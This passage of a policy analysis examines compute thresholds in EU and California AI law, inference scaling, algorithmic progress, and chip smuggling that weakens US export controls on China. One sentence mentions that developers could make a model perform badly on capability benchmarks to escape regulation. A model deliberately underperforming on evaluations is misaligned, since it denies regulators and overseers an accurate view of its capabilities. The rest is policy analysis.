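A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which another program selects the best. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured the second method. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, while 250 attempts produced at least one correct answer for 56% of them. The method works well when a program can test the answers,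 as it often can for software, but it is much less useful when nobody can tell which answer is right.

The cost depends on how often people use the model. With 100 billion parameters, a model performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, 250 attempts take

2 × 10^11 × 10,000 × 250 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

With the compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run, the owner could attempt 20 million problems this way. That much compute per problem would be a heavy load for a popular chatbot, but negligible for a group that wants to solve only a few important problems, such as finding weaknesses in a particular company's software.

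*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it compares attaches a duty to inference. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small model into a larger one. The EU guidelines count the earlier training in the last three cases if the same provider did it, and often if another company did, so inference is the clearest gap of the four.

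Inference counts toward the training total when a developer uses the results for training. Reasoning models learn largely by generating many attempts and reinforcing the successful ones. California explicitly counts reinforcement learning, and the EU's general rule includes computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. But a customer who later runs the finished model for longer adds nothing to either total. Export controls and the American rule on remote access still apply to this customer's chips, because neither depends on whether the chips train a model or run one.

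### What a fixed threshold is worth after two years

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a given capability requires. Developers find better network designs, choose their data more carefully, and set the size of a model and its training data in better proportion. If the necessary compute halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen to

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h).

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated h in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) from models developed between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate was about eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

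| Compute halves every | Needed after two years | Earlier compute that 10^25 FLOP would then match |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

At the slow rate, a developer who stays just below the European threshold in two years could train a model that would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. At the fast rate, the same developer could train a model that would take compute well above the American thresholds to train today.

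Later estimates differ even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements and found that most of the measured gain depended on scale. The change from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, saves much more compute in large models than in small ones. Progress for small models had therefore been far slower than the average rate. By contrast, Aaron Scher argued in December 2025 that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 a year. His estimate includes more than better algorithms, because developers who are catching up can also use distillation and others' published methods. It may still be more relevant to regulators, who have to deal with every means of reaching a dangerous capability.

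Progress eventually makes a fixed threshold too high for some purposes and too low for others. It becomes too high if the aim is to cover a capability that is dangerous in itself. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that the state may then need further laws. The EU's AI Act is concerned with capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. For that purpose, a fixed threshold becomes too low as leading developers spend more, because it then covers many ordinary models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

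### Whether to keep the thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed limits are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Smaller models regularly outperform larger, older ones, and techniques such as using more compute at inference improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. If governments do use thresholds, she recommended that they adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

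Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine which precautions a developer takes, but defended it as a first filter to select models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it takes little effort to calculate. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists.

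Hooker and Heim and Koessler disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and the strength of Hooker's criticism depends on how a law uses its compute threshold. In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has the most advanced capabilities. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. California uses 10^26 operations as part of its definition of a frontier model, so a distilled model below the limit is outside the law however capable it is. Hooker's criticism is therefore stronger against California's law, although a state agency must recommend any changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

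A compute threshold also has to be kept up to date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre, recommends regular reviews of the EU's threshold. It also proposes that providers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for a training run. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025). That would cover fewer ordinary models but also miss more distilled ones. As of April 2026, the Commission had not promised a change.

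Other studies for the research centre describe measures that could be used alongside compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method that combines the results of several benchmarks into one measure of capability, which could catch distilled models that a compute threshold misses. Developers could respond by making a model do badly on the benchmarks, which is harder to detect than a false count of GPU-hours. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes counting how widely people use a model. This suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users.

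*Beyond Training* takes the middle position that thresholds are useful for identifying models during training but cannot govern what happens afterwards. Even identifying models this way depends on companies reporting their compute honestly. In November 2026 several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' compute claims, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If a developer rents its chips, a regulator could check its figures independently against the cloud company's billing records. If a developer has its own data centres, the regulator would need inspections or the signed chip readings proposed by O'Gara and colleagues.

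## What partial evasion does to the effect of compute rules

Some developers will under-report their compute, and some traders will keep smuggling chips. How much evasion a government can accept depends on whether it wants the rule to delay a rival state, reveal where large training runs take place, or keep a dangerous capability away from a small group.

The American controls on chip sales to China are the best case to study because researchers have estimated how much computing power Chinese companies get by each route. But the purpose of these controls is unsettled. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they are mainly about advanced AI, not semiconductors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points to mixed signals from Washington, which reopened a path for H200 sales just as Congress grew more interested in restricting remote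 access.

### Where China's computing power comes from

A restricted country can get computing power in four ways:

total = lawful imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad + domestic chips

The effect of the controls is the gap between this total and what the country would have had without them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated all four terms after the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. It converted every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

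| Source | Estimate, in H100s | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Domestic | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Rented chips make up the largest estimated share, but the ranges for rented and domestic chips overlap, so either could be larger. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst who puts the rented share at roughly 30%. For smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the table used that median, smuggled chips would make up 22% of the total.

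The range for the total seems to come from adding the four low estimates and, separately, the four high ones. ChinaTalk is unlikely to have erred in the same direction on all four, so the range may be too wide. A companion article on ChinaTalk started from the demand for training and running Chinese models and also reached about 2.8 million. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article's calculation assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the answer by roughly 186,000 H100s.

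Counting in H100s also undervalues the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s in the table but would count as about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. The table may overvalue domestic chips, since few outsiders have tested whether they reach their advertised speeds.

The total is growing quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The projection predates the November 2026 rule on remote access.

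### What China would have had without the controls

The amount of compute Chinese companies would have without the controls is much more uncertain than the amount they have now. They would have bought more Nvidia chips, but they would have rented fewer abroad, and Huawei would probably have sold fewer of its own. Adding the extra Nvidia chips to the present total would therefore exaggerate the effect of the controls.

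A rough alternative is to guess what share of the world's stock Chinese companies would have had the use of without the controls. Epoch AI put that stock at around 20 million H100s. At 15%, Chinese companies would have had 3 million H100s, and the controls reduced that by only about 5%. At 25%, they would have had 5 million, and the controls reduced that by 43%.

The evidence is mixed on how much the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so they might not have bought many more chips even without the controls. But China's large technology companies could have afforded more. The $35 billion in their order for RTX PRO 5500 cards would have bought 1.4 million H100s at $25,000 each. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies'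 share of the world's AI computing power had been falling and was just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. American companies were also spending much faster in those years, so the controls can't explain the whole decline.

If factories were already making as many chips as they could, the chips that China did not get went to other buyers. Assuming China would have had 25% of the world's computing power without the controls, the rest of the world would have had three times as much as China, and it now has about six times as much.

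### The price of a smuggled chip

Evasion also makes chips more expensive. If the price rises by a fraction r, the number of chips a fixed budget buys falls by a fraction r ÷ (1 + r), so a 50% premium means a third fewer chips. The table applies this to servers with eight B300s, Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. The first two rows come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The last row comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and uses the American price from April.

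| Date | Price in China | American price | Fewer servers for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 13% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 45% |
| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $550,000 | 82–84% |

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price rose 10% in the United States and 75% in China. Traders told Reuters that supplies had dried up after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March. Demand for computing in China was also rising fast, but enforcement probably explains a good part of the difference.

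The November figures are asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays a warning that many of the sellers may be middlemen or scammers. The new rule on remote access cannot have caused the whole increase. A week before BIS announced the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million, though for a "rack", which may not be the same product. By then, Nvidia was already pressing its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business.

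Rents changed in the same direction. During Joe Biden's presidency, a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggling had apparently made these older chips so plentiful that the controls hardly affected anyone who wanted to rent them. By 2026 Chinese rents had matched or passed American ones, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Telepolis' *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*, and the price of an A100 server had tripled since the end of 2025.

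A smuggled server is also worth less than a lawful one because Nvidia provides no service or support for it. Nobody has published failure rates, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware. Suppose that a tenth of the servers still running failed for good each year. Over four years, an owner would get on average

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) ÷ 4 ≈ 86%

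of the computing that a fully maintained fleet would provide. At the April price, a fixed budget would then buy 53% less computing than it would in the United States, instead of 45% less.

These premiums apply only to smuggled chips, which make up about a sixth of ChinaTalk's total. If everything else cost the normal price, the April premium would raise the average cost of China's computing power by about 13%. But the other routes cost extra too. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to H200s could match the best American supercomputers, but at roughly 50% higher cost.

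A high premium also rewards smugglers. A shipment of 74 B300 servers, the number in the Taiwanese case, would have brought a margin of about $33 million at April's prices, and would bring about $180 million if buyers really paid $3 million each. As enforcement improves, each successful shipment pays for more bribes, shell companies and replicas.

### Signs of a shortage

Chinese companies have told investors that they are short of computing power. On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access could make a future version of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop, and that "It sets everyone back in China." A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that were meant to serve ByteDance. Listed companies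 have little reason to tell shareholders that their products will be late, although companies may exaggerate a shortage to win sympathy or subsidies.

Domestic chips are also scarce. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, adds that Chinese chips still cannot fully replace the H200.

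The Chinese government is responsible for part of the shortage. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. If all had arrived, ChinaTalk's total would have been about a fifth higher.

China's computing power can also grow rapidly during a shortage. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports a projection by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that China's intelligent computing power will grow 87.9% in 2026. The Institute for Progress's projection for 2027 implies a similar rate. At most, then, the controls are making China's computing power grow more slowly than demand.

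### Whether the controls speed up China's own chips

Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a protected market. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia fund Huawei's next chips by buying from Huawei, and they adapt their software to Huawei's hardware, so a rule that reduces China's computing power now could increase it later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that China's abundant energy lets its companies make do with larger numbers of less efficient chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

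In testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan described the country as trying to localise nearly every part of its chip supply chain in the face of the controls. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs since the start of that year. Huawei has also moved up the launch of a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027.

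Critics of the argument point out that Huawei produces far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% even if Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Feith cites Institute for Progress figures that put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much.

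SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Huawei, calculating that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with less than half of its advanced capacity. This is compatible with Epoch AI's low estimate, because dies need high-bandwidth memory to become useful AI chips. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck, and expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese memory. The American restrictions on memory may therefore delay China's switch to domestic chips more than the restrictions on processors encourage it.

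Huawei cannot quickly replace what the controls keep out. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100. Even if each of the 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs that Washington approved counts as only one H100, Huawei would have to make about 1.1 million extra 910Cs to match them. It had made 650,000 by the time of ChinaTalk's estimate. The chip shortage also weakens Huang's energy argument, because cheap electricity doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips.

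Nvidia's argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers is harder to dismiss over ten years, since guaranteed demand can fund memory factories as well as processors. But lifting the controls would probably not stop China's effort to make its own chips. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want independence from American suppliers, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 even when the US government allowed them.

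### Delaying a rival state

A government that wants to delay a rival can accept a good deal of evasion, because delay depends only weakly on the amount that leaks. Suppose that a rival has k times less compute than the leading developers, and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every h months. The rival can then match that capability after about

h × log₂(k) months.

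80,000 Hours puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but puts China's best models only about six and a half months behind. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a 16-fold gap would imply a delay of 32 months. Aaron Scher estimates that for developers who are catching up, the compute needed falls 60-fold in a year, or halves about every two months. That implies a delay of eight months, which is much closer to the observed lag.

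According to ChinaTalk, smuggled and rented chips together raise China's compute from about 1.4 million to 2.8 million H100s. This doubling shortens the delay by h, which is about two months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Smuggling alone shortens it by half a month to two months. These numbers are only a guide, because real laboratories do not put a fixed share of a country's chips into a single run.

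By the same arithmetic, even a perfectly enforced rule can have only a limited effect. If the controls have cut China's computing power by 43%, then at the fast rate they have added less than two months to the delay. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months, but lists a crackdown on distillation among the causes, along with the export controls.

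Officials disagree about how much each month of the US lead in AI matters. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that every month counted because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, it is impossible to say how much smuggling would defeat the purpose of compute rules.

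Measuring the effect in months also leaves out the use of finished models. A country with 43% less computing power can run 43% fewer copies of the same model, whatever its developers have learned from others. Each leaked chip therefore expands a rival's capacity to use AI in proportion to the computing power it adds.

### Keeping large training runs visible

For a government that wants to know about large training runs, how many missing chips end up together matters more than how many are missing in total. About 3,200 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days, and about 32,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in the same time. A hundred thousand smuggled chips scattered among hundreds of universities and small companies could not support either run without extensive coordination.

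Smuggled chips seem to be concentrated in a few large diversions. Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up 89% of it. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000, and about 111,000 are apparently missing from Megaspeed. If the chips in the Super Micro case all reached one owner, which nobody has shown, they could carry out four runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The list probably overstates the concentration, because journalists and prosecutors are more likely to notice large shipments. Small shipments certainly exist too, and one Chinese vendor described customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

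The uncertainty in the estimates shows a lack of visibility. ChinaTalk's high and low totals differ by 3 million H100s, almost a hundred times the number needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Partly for this reason, it recommends a know-your-customer rule, which would give the government reliable numbers even if it blocked nobody.

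The aims of delay and visibility can also conflict. Cloud providers log what their customers rent, but nobody outside China keeps such records for smuggled chips. After the November rule restricted rentals, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a claim by the company GPU Mart that the rule caused the surge. If some of these chips reach China, the rule will have moved them from data centres where American officials could ask for records to places where they cannot. The rule could still reduce China's total computing power. The Institute for Progress had expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If rented capacity stayed at 1 million and nothing replaced the lost growth, China would have about a fifth less computing power at the end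 of 2027 than the institute projected.

### Denying a capability to a small group

A rule meant to stop a small group from building something dangerous can allow almost no evasion. Suppose that 20 groups try to get enough chips and that the rule stops each of them with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a compute rule stops 19 of 20 groups but the one that evades it publishes its model, the other 19 can download that model. If the same rule caused a rival state to lose 95% of the chips it tried to smuggle, it would be a great success as a policy of delay.

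The 3,200 H100s needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP are only about 0.5% of the compute already smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If the compute needed to reach the same capability halves every eight months, 400 H100s would be enough after two years.

High black-market prices offer some protection. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes for the similar B200, the group would need 160 B300 servers to match 3,200 H100s. These would cost about $88 million at the American price and $480 million at the black-market price of $3 million each. A state could afford either, but few private groups could afford the black-market price. A group outside the restricted countries, however, would have no reason to pay it. It could rent the 3,200 H100s for about $14 million, and the export controls would not stop it unless its cloud provider found that it was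 working for a restricted customer.
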